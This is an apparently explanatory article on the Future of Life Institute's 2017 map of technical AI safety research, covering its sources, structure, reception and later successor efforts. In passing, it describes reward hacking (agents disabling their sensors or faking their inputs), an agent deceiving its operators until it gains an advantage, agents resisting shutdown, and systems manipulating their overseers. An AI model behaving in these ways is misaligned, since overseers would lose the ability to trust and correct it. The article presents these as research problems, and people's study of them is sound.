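# The Future of Life Institute's 2017 Map of Technical AI Safety Research

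## Where the map came from, 2015 to January 2017

The Future of Life Institute's AI safety map is an interactive web page that shows the topics of technical AI safety research as a branching diagram. The institute (FLI), which has worked since 2014 to steer powerful technologies away from large-scale risks, released the page in January 2017 with a 71-page text, *The Landscape of AI Safety and Beneficence Research*. Richard Mallah, FLI's director of AI projects, wrote the text. The web page (the landscape map) and the text (the landscape document) have the same content. Mallah meant them as a comprehensive reference for AI researchers who might take up safety work or add it to their existing work. More immediately, he meant them as reading for guests at a conference in Asilomar, California, that month.

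The web page *FLI AI Safety Research Landscape* introduces the map as a synthesis of several research agendas and many other papers. A research agenda is a document listing the problems a group thinks researchers should work on. By the end of 2016 the field had several, and they used different vocabularies.

### A young field with several vocabularies

Technical AI safety research meant work in computer science, mathematics and some philosophy on how to build AI systems that do what people want without causing serious harm. Mallah wanted powerful AI that human operators can safely oversee, that pursues goals people actually care about and that fails gracefully. He described most of the techniques in the landscape document as "still in exploratory phases".

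The people doing this work belonged to largely separate groups. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) described some of them. Engineers of cyber-physical systems (physical machines controlled by software) had mathematically verified the whole US federal system for avoiding aircraft collisions, but had done little on modern machine learning, where such proofs are often infeasible. The Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley worried about AI far more capable than people, and MIRI's work in particular was more philosophical. Machine learning researchers had their own literature on robustness and on safe trial-and-error learning.

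Even when two groups studied the same problem, a reader could easily miss the overlap. In July 2016, MIRI's *New paper* (2016) included a chart that matched topics across three agendas, with one symbol for "different names for the same concept" and another for rougher resemblances. MIRI needed this chart for just three documents, two of them its own, which is probably the best evidence of how hard the field was to enter from outside.

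### The four sources

In a footnote on the first page, Mallah acknowledged borrowing heavily from four documents.

FLI's own contribution was Russell, Dewey and Tegmark's *Research priorities for robust and beneficial artificial intelligence* (2015). It covers economics, law and ethics as well as computer science, and it splits the computer science into four parts:

- Verification means showing that the builders of a system followed its specification correctly ("Did I build the system right?").
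- Validity, which Mallah later renamed validation, means checking that a system which meets its specification also behaves as people want ("Did I build the right system?").
- Security concerns deliberate manipulation by outsiders.
- Control concerns how people can keep or regain command of a system once it is running.

The difference between the first two is clearest in a proof. A verification theorem states that if the environment satisfies assumptions φ, then the system's behaviour satisfies requirements ψ. Even if the proof is correct, the system can still be harmful if φ is false in the real world or ψ is the wrong requirement. Russell and colleagues gave the example of a robot vacuum cleaner instructed to clean up as much dirt as possible. If it can empty its own container, it will dump the dirt and clean it up again indefinitely. The requirement should have been a clean floor. No proof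 can fully guarantee that a system is beneficial, because nobody has a formal definition of "beneficial".

The paper then returns to the same four headings for much more capable systems. Under verification, it asks how a system that rewrites itself could trust its successor's reasoning, given that Gödel's incompleteness theorem prevents a formal system from proving similar systems reliable in the obvious way. Under control, it calls for "corrigible" systems, which do not resist people who want to shut them down or change them.

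FLI also prepared a longer companion for prospective grant applicants, *A survey of research questions for robust and beneficial AI*. It keeps the four headings and divides them more finely. Security, for instance, gains sections on software, hardware and psychological containment and on tripwires, which detect a system's misbehaviour and set off a response. Containment and tripwires reappear as topics in Mallah's document two years later. Safety research was still somewhat contentious among AI researchers, and *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2016), a later version of the shorter paper, answered critics who had called the agenda "anti-AI".

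MIRI's first agenda dates from December 2014. MIRI's *Our new technical research agenda overview* (2014) announced it as a plan for aligning superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms the best human minds in practically every field. MIRI retitled the agenda in 2016, according to a note later added to the overview. Now called *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014), it divides the work into three parts: designing agents that reliably pursue whatever goals they have, making agents tolerant of their programmers' mistakes, and specifying good goals.

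Most of their problems are mathematical. One is logical uncertainty. For example, someone might know every part of a complicated machine that drops a ball from one of two chutes and still not know which chute the ball will come out of, because working it out takes too long. Standard probability theory can't represent this kind of ignorance, since it assumes a reasoner who already knows every consequence of what they believe. Another is the shutdown problem, which is to find preferences that make an agent switch off when someone presses a button, without giving it a reason to press the button itself or to stop anyone else from pressing it.

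Soares and Fallenstein said they chose problems that few people were working on. They left out program verification, which they considered crucial, because an active community already studied it. This is a sensible way for a small institute to choose its work, but someone who read only this agenda would get a very skewed picture of the field, with one of its largest and oldest parts missing.

MIRI's second agenda, *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016), stays closer to existing techniques. It lists eight topics under two aims, specifying the right objective and limiting the damage when the objective is slightly wrong. Its best-known illustration is a parable about a US army neural network that seemed to have learned to tell Soviet tanks from American ones. The researchers then noticed that all the Soviet tanks had been photographed in sunshine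 and the American ones under cloud, so the network had learned to recognise brightness instead. Taylor and colleagues wanted a classifier that would detect that its training data included no Soviet tanks on cloudy days and request clarification. A related topic, conservative concepts, would have the system err on the safe side without asking. For example, a cooking robot unsure whether cats are food should assume that they are not.

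MIRI planned to spend about half its time on this second agenda, but the agenda did not last long. According to *Agent foundations*, a page on the personal wiki Issawiki, MIRI cancelled it when two of its four authors, Jessica Taylor and Patrick LaVictoire, left.

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, the last of the four, came mostly from researchers at Google Brain and OpenAI and covered only accidents in modern machine learning. Amodei and colleagues sorted accidents by where in the design process things went wrong, using an office cleaning robot as their example throughout. The designer may have written down the wrong objective, so that the robot knocks over a vase because that is quicker (a negative side effect) or disables its own vision so that it sees no mess (reward hacking). The objective may be right but impractical to check often, which creates the problem of scalable oversight, or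 supervising a system well with limited human feedback. For example, the robot should treat a stray phone differently from a stray sweet wrapper, but it cannot keep asking whose they are. The learning may also go wrong even when the objective is right, as when the robot experiments by putting a wet mop into an electrical socket, or applies habits learned in an office to a factory floor.

This scheme has lasted better than the others. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) still called *Concrete Problems* "a commonly cited taxonomy", although the later paper also tested three of the problems against real cases and looked for what the categories miss.

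### How Mallah combined them

The 2015 priorities paper credits Mallah and Janos Kramar with "major input", and Mallah also supplied project ideas for the longer survey. On 1 April 2016 he gave a talk at a conference in Sestri Levante, Italy. The slides, which a presentation-sharing site has reposted, look much like a first sketch of the map.

Mallah (2016), in *AI Safety and Beneficence*, arranged research in two ways. The first, a "stack" continuum, placed verification, validation, security and control on a rough scale between users and "metal", the hardware. The second, an "anchor" continuum, arranged about ten lines of research by time. It seems to run from problems that learning systems already had, such as coping with data unlike their training data, to more distant ones, such as safe self-modification, though Mallah added that progress was already possible on all of them. Under seven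 of these lines, Mallah named seventeen researchers and their projects. Thirteen of the researchers later spoke at Asilomar as winners of FLI grants, so the sketch partly reflected what FLI was funding.

Several of its headings, including "concept geometry", "causal accounting" and "projecting behavioral bounds", remain in the landscape document. Mallah kept the four-part division as the top level of the map but dropped the ordering by time, which might have helped a beginner see which problems were already pressing.

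Four of the map's five top-level branches therefore come directly from the 2015 priorities paper. Verification, Security and Control keep their names, and "validity" becomes Validation. The fifth branch, Foundations, is a new heading, and much of its content is MIRI's mathematics. The subject was not new to FLI, though. Foundations repeats, almost word for word, a sentence about formal logic, probability and decision theory that Russell and colleagues had put under validity.

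Fitting overlapping topics from different agendas into one tree was harder. The table shows some of the matches in MIRI's chart and where Mallah placed them.

| Soares and Fallenstein | Taylor and colleagues | Amodei and colleagues | Place in the landscape document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguity identification | Inductive ambiguity identification | Robustness to distributional shift | Validation; the third sits under the second |
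| Domesticity | Impact measures | Avoiding negative side effects | Validation; each sits under the one before |
| Realistic world-models | Generalizable environmental goals | Avoiding reward hacking | Validation; the second sits under the third, the first elsewhere |
| (no match) | Informed oversight | Scalable oversight | Control; informed oversight sits under scalable oversight |

A tree has no good way to show that two topics are the same. MIRI had treated "domesticity" and "impact measures" as two names for one concept. Mallah made impact measures a subtopic of domesticity, and widened domesticity to include safe exploration and "mild optimization" (designing systems that stop once a goal is well enough achieved). That is a reasonable choice, but it gives "domesticity" a broader meaning than readers of MIRI's papers will be used to.

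Some topics also changed branches. Domesticity moved from control in 2015 to validation in 2017. Interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a trained system, moved from validation to control after the Italian talk. Taylor and colleagues regarded corrigibility as part of the larger problem of averting a system's incentives to deceive people or compete with them for resources, but Mallah put corrigibility under Control and the larger problem under Validation. I doubt a newcomer would learn much from which of these two branches a topic is in.

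### Asilomar, January 2017

The surviving text is version 0.41, which Mallah last edited on 2 January 2017, the day before guests began to arrive at Asilomar. Its subtitle is "Input for Brainstorming at Beneficial AI 2017". In a footnote, Mallah thanked fifteen people for feedback, including at least one author of each of the four sources: Max Tegmark for the FLI priorities, Nate Soares for agent foundations, Jessica Taylor and Andrew Critch for the machine learning agenda, and Paul Christiano for *Concrete Problems*. Their feedback is some reassurance that the map does not badly misrepresent the agendas it combines, though the footnote doesn't include what anyone read or changed.

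The event opened with a two-day workshop for the recipients of FLI's 37 research grants, followed by a conference of two and a half days. FLI's annual report, *Making a Difference* (2017), counted 146 participants at the conference, including the AI researchers Stuart Russell and Yoshua Bengio, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, and Elon Musk and Larry Page from industry. *Beneficial AI 2017* (Conn, 2017), which contains the programme and a list of attendees, names fourteen of the fifteen people Mallah had thanked. Mallah was one of the local organisers. On 7 January he sat on a panel about the technical research agenda with Soares, Dario Amodei and three others. Soares and Amodei were lead authors of two of the map's sources.

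The map played a small part at the conference. Viktoriya Krakovna, a researcher at DeepMind and a co-founder of FLI, spoke in the opening session on 6 January. A set of slides very likely from that talk, *Highlights from Asilomar workshop on Beneficial AI*, shows the map's web address above the words "Much more remains to be done...". The preceding slides group the workshop's projects under value learning, robust self-modification, anomaly detection, and governance and policy, whereas the map divides the field differently. The programme lists several breakout sessions without their subjects, so it is unclear whether any group used the map for the brainstorming Mallah had in mind. The conference became known for the 23 Asilomar AI Principles, a statement on how people should develop AI. The *FLI January, 2017 Newsletter* (2017) led with the principles, linked to videos of the talks and promoted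 a podcast with Mallah, but did not mention the map.

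## The map itself: five branches, 228 topics and the links between them

Mallah arranged the field as a tree. Its five branches divide into narrower topics, up to six levels deep counting the branch as the first. Every topic, broad or narrow, has its own discussion. The table of contents of the Future of Life Institute's landscape document lists 228 topics, or 223 without the five branch headings, and more than half are in one branch.

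| Branch | Topics, including the branch heading | Main subdivisions |
|---|---|---|
| Foundations | 27 | Rational agency; consistent decision making; limits on what a system could do |
| Verification | 12 | Formal software verification; automated vulnerability finding; verification of intelligent systems; verification of self-improvement; implementation testing |
| Validation | 138 | Instrumental incentives (29); reward hacking (16); value alignment (34); contextual awareness (52); psychological analogues (5); testing (1) |
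| Security | 20 | Standard IT security; red teams; tripwires; containment; improper behaviour by outsiders; privileged biases; attacks on norms; misuse |
| Control | 31 | Computational deference; oversight |

### Foundations and Verification

Foundations covers open problems in mathematics and philosophy that matter to several areas of safety. Its part on rational agency includes logical uncertainty and ethical questions, such as how to combine many people's preferences and how to act when unsure which moral theory is right. One short node, Ethical Motivation, addresses the possibility that an agent knows the best ethical theory but doesn't act on it. The agent's designers would therefore also have to make it follow the theory.

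The part on decision making is more technical. Nontransitive Options covers agents whose preferences run in a loop, preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. The standard axioms of decision theory rule out such loops, but Mallah expected that deep learning systems would almost certainly violate at least one of the axioms. The open problem is to build an agent that copes with this and has no incentive to rewrite itself into a different agent. Another node, Open Source Game Theory, is about how agents should act when they can read each other's source code. This situation never arises for human players but could for programs, especially when one creates another that it needs to trust.

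The standard success story in Verification is seL4, the core of an operating system. Researchers checked it mathematically against a formal specification, which gives strong guarantees against crashes and unsafe operations. Machine learning is harder to verify because a system's behavior depends more on data than on code. Engineers would have to verify both the learning program and what it has learned, and allow for changes as new data arrives.

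Theorem provers can handle larger systems than model checkers, the other main kind of verification tool, but for software of practical size they produce proofs that are too unwieldy for most developers to use. Mallah gave this problem its own topic, Making Verification More User Friendly. Developers can still test software that nobody has proved correct. Unit tests, which check small pieces of a program, can catch some failures in an AI system, but the system might meet far too many situations for developers to test even a representative sample.

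### Validation, the largest branch

Mallah took validation to include both checking that a system behaves as people want and making sure that an agent understands its environment and its own decisions. Under that definition, almost any work that makes AI less likely to misunderstand something counts as validation.

The first large group of topics covers unwanted side effects and instrumental incentives, the pressures that lead an agent with almost any goal to seek more time, power and resources. One proposed remedy is quantilization. A quantilizer picks at random from some top percentage of actions instead of always taking the highest-scoring one, so it is less likely to choose an extreme action that nobody foresaw. Another remedy, Penalize Influence, punishes the agent for being in a position to cause side effects, whether or not it causes any. Mallah included the objection that an agent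 punished for gathering control has a reason to deceive and appease its operators until it has a decisive advantage.

Reward hacking has sixteen topics, several of which deal with an agent that feeds itself false sensory data because that data earns a high reward. The node Detecting Channel Switching describes a way to catch this by monitoring some features of the real world that normally change slowly. A sudden jump in them may mean that the agent has swapped its real input for an invented one.

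Value alignment, with 34 topics, is about getting human values into a system. In inverse reinforcement learning, a prominent family of methods, a system watches what someone does and infers what they want. The weakness is that it assumes people act to get what they want, when they are often irrational or ill-informed. Even if a system learned people's values perfectly, there would still be the question of whether it should update them. Mallah gives the example of an agent built hundreds of years ago and never allowed to change its values. Its behaviour would look very odd today.

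The biggest group, Increasing Contextual Awareness, has 52 topics, more than Security and Control combined. It covers how a system represents the world, acquires common sense and recognises gaps in its knowledge. In Knows-What-It-Knows Learning, for instance, a system keeps a set of plausible hypotheses and, when their predictions differ, reports that the case is unclear and asks a person.

Validation's size is a poor guide to its importance. The branch is large partly because other people had already divided some of its subjects finely. Robustness to distributional shift (coping with data unlike the training data) has ten subtopics, and Mallah cites *Concrete Problems* for each. All 24 of the map's sixth-level topics are in Validation. The branch also includes a lot of work that AI researchers would do anyway, such as common sense reasoning and combining neural networks with explicit symbols.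 Including it probably suited the AI researchers Mallah was writing for, who could find their own speciality on the map and see how it might relate to safety, but it makes research specific to safety harder to find.

### Security and Control

Security covers bad-faith corruption and attacks. Some topics are ordinary computer security applied to AI, and others are specific to learning systems. A tripwire, for example, is a plausible-looking vulnerability with an alarm attached, which an agent would be expected to exploit only if it were gaming its reward. Under Sensibility-Triggered Defense, an agent treats a data source as suspect if the data pushes against one of the agent's core values.

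Russell and colleagues had defined security as preventing manipulation by unauthorised parties. Mallah added Misuse Risk, the danger that a system's authorised operators will use it to do harm. In a three-sentence entry, he mentioned one possible safeguard, requiring a large number of operators, and called the subject "very underexplored".

Control has two halves, Computational Deference and Oversight. Computational Deference covers designs that make an agent accept its operators' authority. The aim of Utility Indifference, for example, is an agent that doesn't care whether people replace its objective, and so has no reason to cause or prevent the change. Control Transfer is about recognising when control should pass to or from a person. In the introduction to Computational Deference, Mallah adds that designers sometimes have to allow for the person's behaviour too, as when a self-driving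 car needs an inattentive user to take over. Oversight covers ways for operators to monitor and direct a system and to know enough to do so well.

Mallah assigns an agent's self-control and reliable decision making to Validation, and control by operators to Control. Domesticity (keeping an agent's impact on the world low) therefore went to Validation and corrigibility stayed in Control, although *A survey of research questions for robust and beneficial AI* had put them under a single heading. Temporal discount rates, which Russell and colleagues had put under Control, also went to Validation. An agent with a high discount rate cares less about the distant future, which may give it less reason to hoard resources.

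The rule doesn't settle every case. Error-Tolerant Agent Design, a Validation node, covers systems that accept correction even when they could prevent it, which is nearly what corrigibility means. An agent that lets people correct it is controlling itself and is also under its operators' control, so any boundary between the two nodes will be somewhat arbitrary. Mallah dealt with this by linking them.

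### Following the links

Readers of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Research Landscape* can drag the diagram to move around it and scroll to zoom. Hovering over a node shows a short definition, and clicking it opens the longer discussion. Orange cross-links connect nodes in different parts of the tree, and hovering over one shows the reason for it. The page needs a large screen and doesn't work well on a phone.

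The definitions are brief. Forbes (2018) reproduced several from the Future of Life Institute's *Value Alignment Research Landscape*, a wider map with the same interface, where Control is "structural methods for operators to maintain control over advanced agents". A definition of this length is enough for readers to decide whether to click on a topic, but beginners will need the discussion to understand most of the topics.

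The landscape document links its topics through roughly 200 sentences that begin "See section" and usually give a reason. Without the links, a newcomer who wants to know how people can check the work of a system more capable than they are would naturally go from Control to Oversight and then to Scalable Oversight, which has ten subtopics on how to make the most of scarce human feedback.

Several of the ten come from Amodei and colleagues. In distant supervision, people give a system general information instead of grading its individual decisions, such as telling a language system that sentences contain at least one noun on average. In hierarchical reinforcement learning, a top-level agent sets tasks and rewards for agents below it, which do the same for agents below them. If those rewards are slightly wrong, the lower agents may not pursue the top-level agent's goals, just as the top-level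 agent may not pursue people's goals. Mallah called hierarchical reinforcement learning "somewhat of a microcosm of AI safety overall".

The tenth subtopic is Informed Oversight. The discussion starts with the easier case, where the overseer is more powerful and better informed than the system it is training. Oversight is harder when the system is capable enough to manipulate its human supervisors or get round them. Mallah suggested that theorists begin by asking what guarantees would justify people's confidence that they can assess such a system. Researchers are still working on this problem. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight*, a paper from November 2026, describes training a language model to answer an overseer's questions about its own behaviour.

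From Informed Oversight, Mallah linked to three other nodes:

- Monitoring, because it gives operators ways to be informed.
- Transparent Reinforcement Learners, because a learning system that people can see into might make informed oversight practical.
- Value Alignment, because methods for giving systems human values may need informed oversight if they are to work at larger scales.

The first two links lead to work elsewhere in the Control branch that informed oversight could use. The third leads to work in the Validation branch that may depend on informed oversight. Mallah also linked to informed oversight from Value Alignment, adding that progress on it might change how researchers understand the problem of giving a system values.

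The map's links can show a newcomer to informed oversight that someone working on the transparency of learning systems might supply the missing piece, and that the result matters to people in value alignment. A reading list would give them the main papers but probably not these connections. Other links put topics in order. According to Mallah, preventing reward hacking is a prerequisite for keeping an agent's goals stable, and stable goals are a prerequisite for corrigibility. These topics are in Validation, Foundations and Control, so the tree alone doesn't show this order. The links also help with topics that seem remote from practice, such as Open Source Game Theory. Seven other nodes point to it, including one in Control about how one algorithm could control another.

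The links vary in quality. For about a fifth of them, Mallah listed related topics without giving a reason. Theory of Counterfactuals has ten such links in one sentence, including two that are too vague to be useful because they point to the whole of Verification and the whole of Security. Many of the reasons he did give are his own judgement, without a citation. The links are good leads for a newcomer, but they aren't settled findings about how the field fits together.

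### Duplicates and the lack of ranking

A tree gives each node one place, but some techniques serve two purposes. Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, for example, treats a person and a machine as partners in a game where both try to get what the person wants, but only the person knows what that is. Mallah put this technique in Validation as a way to learn values before a system starts work, and again in Control as a way to direct the system while it is running. Both entries begin with the same two sentences. The Validation entry refers readers to the Control entry, but the Control entry mistakenly refers to itself instead of the Validation entry.

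This slip matters less than the duplication, which was deliberate. Techniques for learning human judgement also have a node in each branch, and there the links work in both directions. The distinction between learning beforehand and learning on the job is useful, and a single node might have hidden it. But the duplication also means that the map's 228 entries cover fewer than 228 separate ideas.

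Research that combines topics is harder to place. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, a paper from May 2026, proposes having several imperfect overseers score both an agent's action and a cautious baseline, such as doing nothing, and penalising the agent when the scores differ. The penalty belongs with impact measures in Validation and the pooling of overseers' judgements belongs with scalable oversight in Control, but Mallah drew no direct link between those two nodes.

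The larger gap is that the map doesn't show which topics are most important or most difficult, or how many people work on each. Model Repair, a narrow response to distributional shift, has a node just as Misuse Risk does. In the discussions, Mallah described at least eight subjects as underexplored, including informed oversight, and wrote that there was "extremely little research" on how one algorithm can control another in general, but a reader has to open the right nodes to find these remarks.

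Mallah, however, was trying to make "a comprehensive map and reference set for the field". A reference work doesn't have to rank its entries, and a ranking would have gone out of date faster than the definitions. Mallah also thought it prudent to support a portfolio of approaches, because research teams were working from very different assumptions about AI and nobody knew which would prove right. He credited this argument to Russell and colleagues, whose paper offers its topics as examples and never uses the word "portfolio".

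The argument is a good reason to include many approaches but a weaker one for presenting them all alike, since anyone with a portfolio still has to decide how much to put into each part. A funder can spread money over dozens of topics, but a newcomer can seriously work on only one or two. The closest thing to a guide is the landscape document's citations, which at least show where people had been publishing. Mallah cited about thirty works on making learning systems transparent and only one on controlling another algorithm.

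## How the map was received, and the attempts to renew it, 2017 to 2022

In 2017 FLI's website had a reading list for people new to the field, *Introductory Resources on AI Safety Research* (Krakovna, 2016), which didn't include the map. Viktoriya Krakovna first published the list before the map existed, but later added several papers from 2017. The version on Krakovna's personal blog (Krakovna, 2017) is dated 19 October, nine months after the map came out. Krakovna knew about the map, having shown its web address on a slide around the time of the Asilomar workshop.

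Under "Technical overviews", the list has both of MIRI's agendas, *Concrete Problems* and a 2015 survey from FLI. The first three are among Mallah's four sources, and the survey is closely related to the fourth. A newcomer who followed the list would therefore have read much of the material behind the map without learning that Mallah had already combined it.

The omission may follow from the rules for the list, though Krakovna didn't explain it. Krakovna chose items for relevance or brevity and didn't try to be comprehensive. The list also leaves out papers on "less neglected areas" such as distributional shift and interpretability, for which Krakovna referred readers to *Concrete Problems* and a bibliography from the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley. Krakovna was judging where a new researcher's effort would count most, which the map doesn't attempt. For someone with only a few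 weekends to read, the list was probably the better place to start, though it has very little on how the topics relate to each other.

FLI didn't promote the map much either. Its *Making a Difference Annual Report* (2017) counted nearly a million visitors to the website and over half a million readers of the most popular page, an introduction to the benefits and risks of AI. Under interactive features, the report mentioned a survey on superintelligence that drew over 50,000 people and some older apps about nuclear weapons, but not the map. The *Making a Difference Annual Report* (2018) presented new resource pages on AI policy, biotechnology and nuclear divestment, and didn't mention the map either. Annual reports are partly written for donors, so this is weak evidence, but FLI would probably have mentioned the map if it had drawn a large audience. FLI doesn't seem to have published visitor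 figures for it, and there is no sign of a published review or of a course that used it.

### A wider map, with ethics and governance

FLI thought the map was worth extending, and by 28 February 2018 it had put a second one online, the value alignment map. It gave out the web address in its podcast *AI and the Value Alignment Problem with Meia Chita-Tegmark and Lucas Perry* (2018). Perry, a project coordinator at FLI with a background in philosophy, had made the second map with help from colleagues including Mallah and Jessica Cussins.

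The new map keeps the five technical branches and adds two, Ethics and Governance. Ethics includes theories of how people ought to act, metaethics (whether moral claims can be true, and what would make them true) and the psychology of moral judgement. Governance covers law, policy and international coordination, including how to avoid a winner-take-all race to build powerful AI. The introduction reuses much of the first map's wording and adds ethics and governance to the literatures it draws on.

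Perry thought that people had treated value alignment as a purely technical problem. Engineers who could make a system pursue any goal would still need to know which goal to give it, and they would need political conditions in which nobody felt forced to skip safety work to finish first. In December 2017 FLI had held a workshop on this in Long Beach, California, with the Berggruen Institute and the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research. Meia Chita-Tegmark, a co-founder of FLI and a social psychologist, remembered a roboticist there asking the ethicists to "just tell me what to implement in my system". The ethicists wanted the engineers to explain what ethical issues they were facing. According to Perry, the participants couldn't even agree on the minimum conditions for safely deploying artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any intellectual task a person can.

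Inverse reinforcement learning is an example of why a wider map might help. The first map treats it as a technical method for learning what people want. Chita-Tegmark asked whether people have access to their own preferences, and how they choose when those preferences conflict. Perry added that the method also depends on questions in law and in the theory of value. An engineer could work on it for years without encountering any of these questions. Perry guessed that most safety researchers didn't know much metaethics, and that ethicists spent little time on how inverse reinforcement learning is done. Perry hoped the map would introduce specialists to each other's concepts.

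Mallah's map had a different purpose, which was to help AI researchers find safety problems near their own work. The second map is more useful to a philosopher or lawyer who wants to know whether the field has room for them. It's no easier for a beginner to use, since it adds two branches to a diagram that was already very large. It also doesn't help set priorities, and Perry called it an open question how to divide limited money and effort among technical work, ethics and governance.

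FLI treated the second map as a draft. In April 2018 Perry started a podcast series on alignment. On the first episode's page, FLI recommended "a preliminary map" to listeners interested in how the disciplines connect. FLI was still calling the map preliminary in January 2019, and the text behind it was still Mallah's from 2017.

The wider map got some outside attention. In September 2018 Forbes described it as "a visual map of interdisciplinary issues to be addressed". Mallah and Perry presented it to a full house at a café on 1 October. The host, Long Now Boston, called it a tool for taking stock of research "that is being done or that should be done" in its write-up, *The Knife Edge of Value Alignment in AI* (2018). That description is generous, because the nodes are topics, not projects, and a reader can't easily tell which of them anyone is currently working on.

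### Planning a successor by consensus

A larger group made the next attempt at a workshop on AI safety in Macao, held on 11 and 12 August 2019 alongside the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence (IJCAI). Mallah was one of eight editors of its papers, *Proceedings of the Workshop on Artificial Intelligence Safety 2019* (Espinoza, Yu and colleagues, 2019). The others came from universities, the French atomic energy commission and the defence and electronics company Thales. According to the University of York's *AI Safety 2019* (2019), the organisers set aside the second day for talks and discussions on an "AI Safety Landscape", intended to give an overview of the field's needs, challenges, state of the art and practice. The organisers of SafeAI, a sister workshop, later described that day as the start of the Landscape initiative.

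The organisers' slides, *AI Safety Landscape* (Espinoza, Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues), explain that they wanted a landscape because AI safety was stretching the older discipline of safety engineering, and people from the two fields needed to agree on what their terms meant. MIRI's 2016 chart had dealt with a similar problem, but only among people who already thought of themselves as working on AI safety. The new group also wanted to include engineers who assure and approve systems for use.

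Mallah had written the 2017 map alone and then asked for comments, but the new group wanted to agree on the contents at open meetings held alongside two annual workshops. They wanted to include only "generally accepted knowledge", meaning knowledge that applies to most AI safety problems. They would start with workshop reports and perhaps end with a body of knowledge, a formal reference that sets out what people working in a field should know. They planned to coordinate with three existing efforts: FLI's map, a body of knowledge from the Assuring Autonomy International Programme, and DeepMind's division of the field into specification, robustness and assurance.

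Newcomers to the 2017 map have to trust one person's view of where topics belong and why they are connected. Consensus among many specialists would be better grounds for trust, but it is slow to reach and tends to favour settled subjects. Most of the techniques it covered were still exploratory, so a strict rule of including only accepted knowledge could have excluded much of what made the map useful to researchers.

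The group met again on 6 February 2020, at Bloomberg's offices. Participants wanted an interactive online knowledge base, with a working group to run it, moderators and some incentive to contribute. It would serve researchers at all levels, engineers in industry, regulators and policymakers, and others such as journalists and laypeople. Its layout would change to suit the user's situation, with a different starting point for each of these groups. It might be organised around questions, and it would match up terms that different communities used for the same thing. Participants were unsure whether it should be a wiki.

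Separate entry points would have dealt with a weakness of the 2017 map, where a regulator and a machine learning student both start from the same five headings. They would also have made the successor much harder to build, because the organisers would have had to work out its value to each of four audiences, which they hadn't yet done.

Participants also asked what a successor should cover, including whether it should address AGI. One reason to include AGI was that many of its safety problems, such as value alignment and making a system's decisions explainable, have counterparts in existing systems. But AGI was still hypothetical, and some of its problems wouldn't appear in practice until much more powerful systems existed, so engineers and regulators might have little use for them in the near term. The 2017 map deliberately includes both kinds of problem. Leaving out AGI would have made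 a successor easier to use in industry, but would probably have removed much of the Foundations branch.

The top-level categories caused more trouble. After the discussion, the organisers noted these points, among others, about their draft:

- Policy and governance were missing.
- Ethics might need a category of its own.
- Foundations might need splitting, with theory in one part and context and risk assessment in the other.
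- Runtime monitoring, which means checking a system while it operates, might belong under architecture.
- It was unclear where interaction between machines should go.

They were also asking whether to build on existing taxonomies or start from scratch. It's a little surprising that this question was still open, since FLI had added ethics and governance to its own map two years earlier and Mallah was among the organisers. But the safety engineers had their own ways of dividing the subject, and Mallah's four original headings came from a paper written mainly for AI researchers.

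By the end of the meeting, people from more than a dozen organisations had promised to contribute. Espinoza and colleagues named the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory, the Assuring Autonomy programme and DEEL, a research project on dependable AI, as the likely main contributors. A specification was to follow in a couple of months, covering governance, the form of the product, revised categories and how to sustain the work. The next meeting was planned for IJCAI 2020 in Japan. The call for papers for AISafety 2020 invited position papers of two to four pages on the landscape, the same length as for general topics.

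### How the successor ended

The initiative became the Consortium on the Landscape of AI Safety (CLAIS). A volunteer who worked on it gives the best account of what happened next.

In 2020 this volunteer had compiled an annotated list of alignment resources, which included the 2017 map and accurately described its tree and secondary links. The list opened with the complaint that, after years of reading, the compiler could recognise most of the field's arguments but got little practical advice from them. Research groups, the compiler wrote, explained which problems they would work on but seldom why those problems mattered more than another group's. The compiler had found useful mapping work but nothing that would help people choose. The complaint was about the field in general, but it applies fairly well to a map that gives every node the same standing.

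Mallah got in touch after seeing the list and asked for help with the next version of the map. It was to be a body of knowledge covering both AGI and safety methods for current machine learning, so by then the planners had apparently settled the argument over whether to include AGI. Design documents existed for the interactive features, and the volunteer offered to build the interface, but stopped in April 2021 without publishing a prototype. The volunteer later admitted to having overestimated both their web development skills and their ability to work during a lockdown.

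The volunteer said that CLAIS wound down for reasons unrelated to the missing interface, but didn't say what they were. The pandemic probably contributed, because the group had planned to reach agreement mainly at face-to-face meetings and the lockdowns began within weeks of the second one. The plan was also very demanding for people with other jobs, who had to agree on a structure for the whole field, write the content, build software that adapted to its users and keep it all current.

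It isn't clear exactly when CLAIS ended. An entry in an online directory of standards organisations, *Consortium on the Landscape of AI Safety (CLAIS)* (2021), still listed it as active on 1 October 2021. According to the entry, the knowledge base would cover terminology, technologies, research gaps and the people and groups working in each area. Listing the people and groups would have been especially useful to newcomers, who could have seen whom to contact about a topic as well as what to read. But the entry is only a short statement of aims, and the directory may have copied it from the consortium's own description.

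In 2022 a reader who had come across the value alignment map in early 2021 asked publicly what had happened to it. The reader had found it useful for getting a sense of the different topics, but had rarely seen anyone mention it and had found no newer version after half an hour of searching. The former volunteer replied that there was no newer version, and knew of no plans for one. The volunteer also knew of no outside review of the map beyond the comments Mallah had received while writing it. Other resources were more current, but none was as interactive.

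Another person, who hadn't seen the map before, thought it was a very good attempt by one person and complete in the way an encyclopedia entry is, but not much of a guide to research in progress. This was a first impression, and one satisfied reader is weak evidence of how others received the map. But the two reactions are consistent. Four years after Mallah wrote it, the map still gave a newcomer a sense of the subject but no longer showed what researchers were doing.

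The first reader wanted a map that also showed laboratories, people and papers, and considered starting one with FLI's as a blueprint. A $1,150 prize was on offer at the time for a visual map of the AGI safety field, but the reader thought that was too little to get one made.

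## Later maps and overviews, 2018 to 2026

A map of laboratories and people appeared in 2023. Nonlinear, a group that supports AI safety projects, helped fund it through a bounty, which was quite possibly the prize that had looked too small. The map is one of many overviews that other groups have made since 2017. Some show organisations, some sort papers by computer, and some list the problems that experts consider most pressing.

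### Who is working on what

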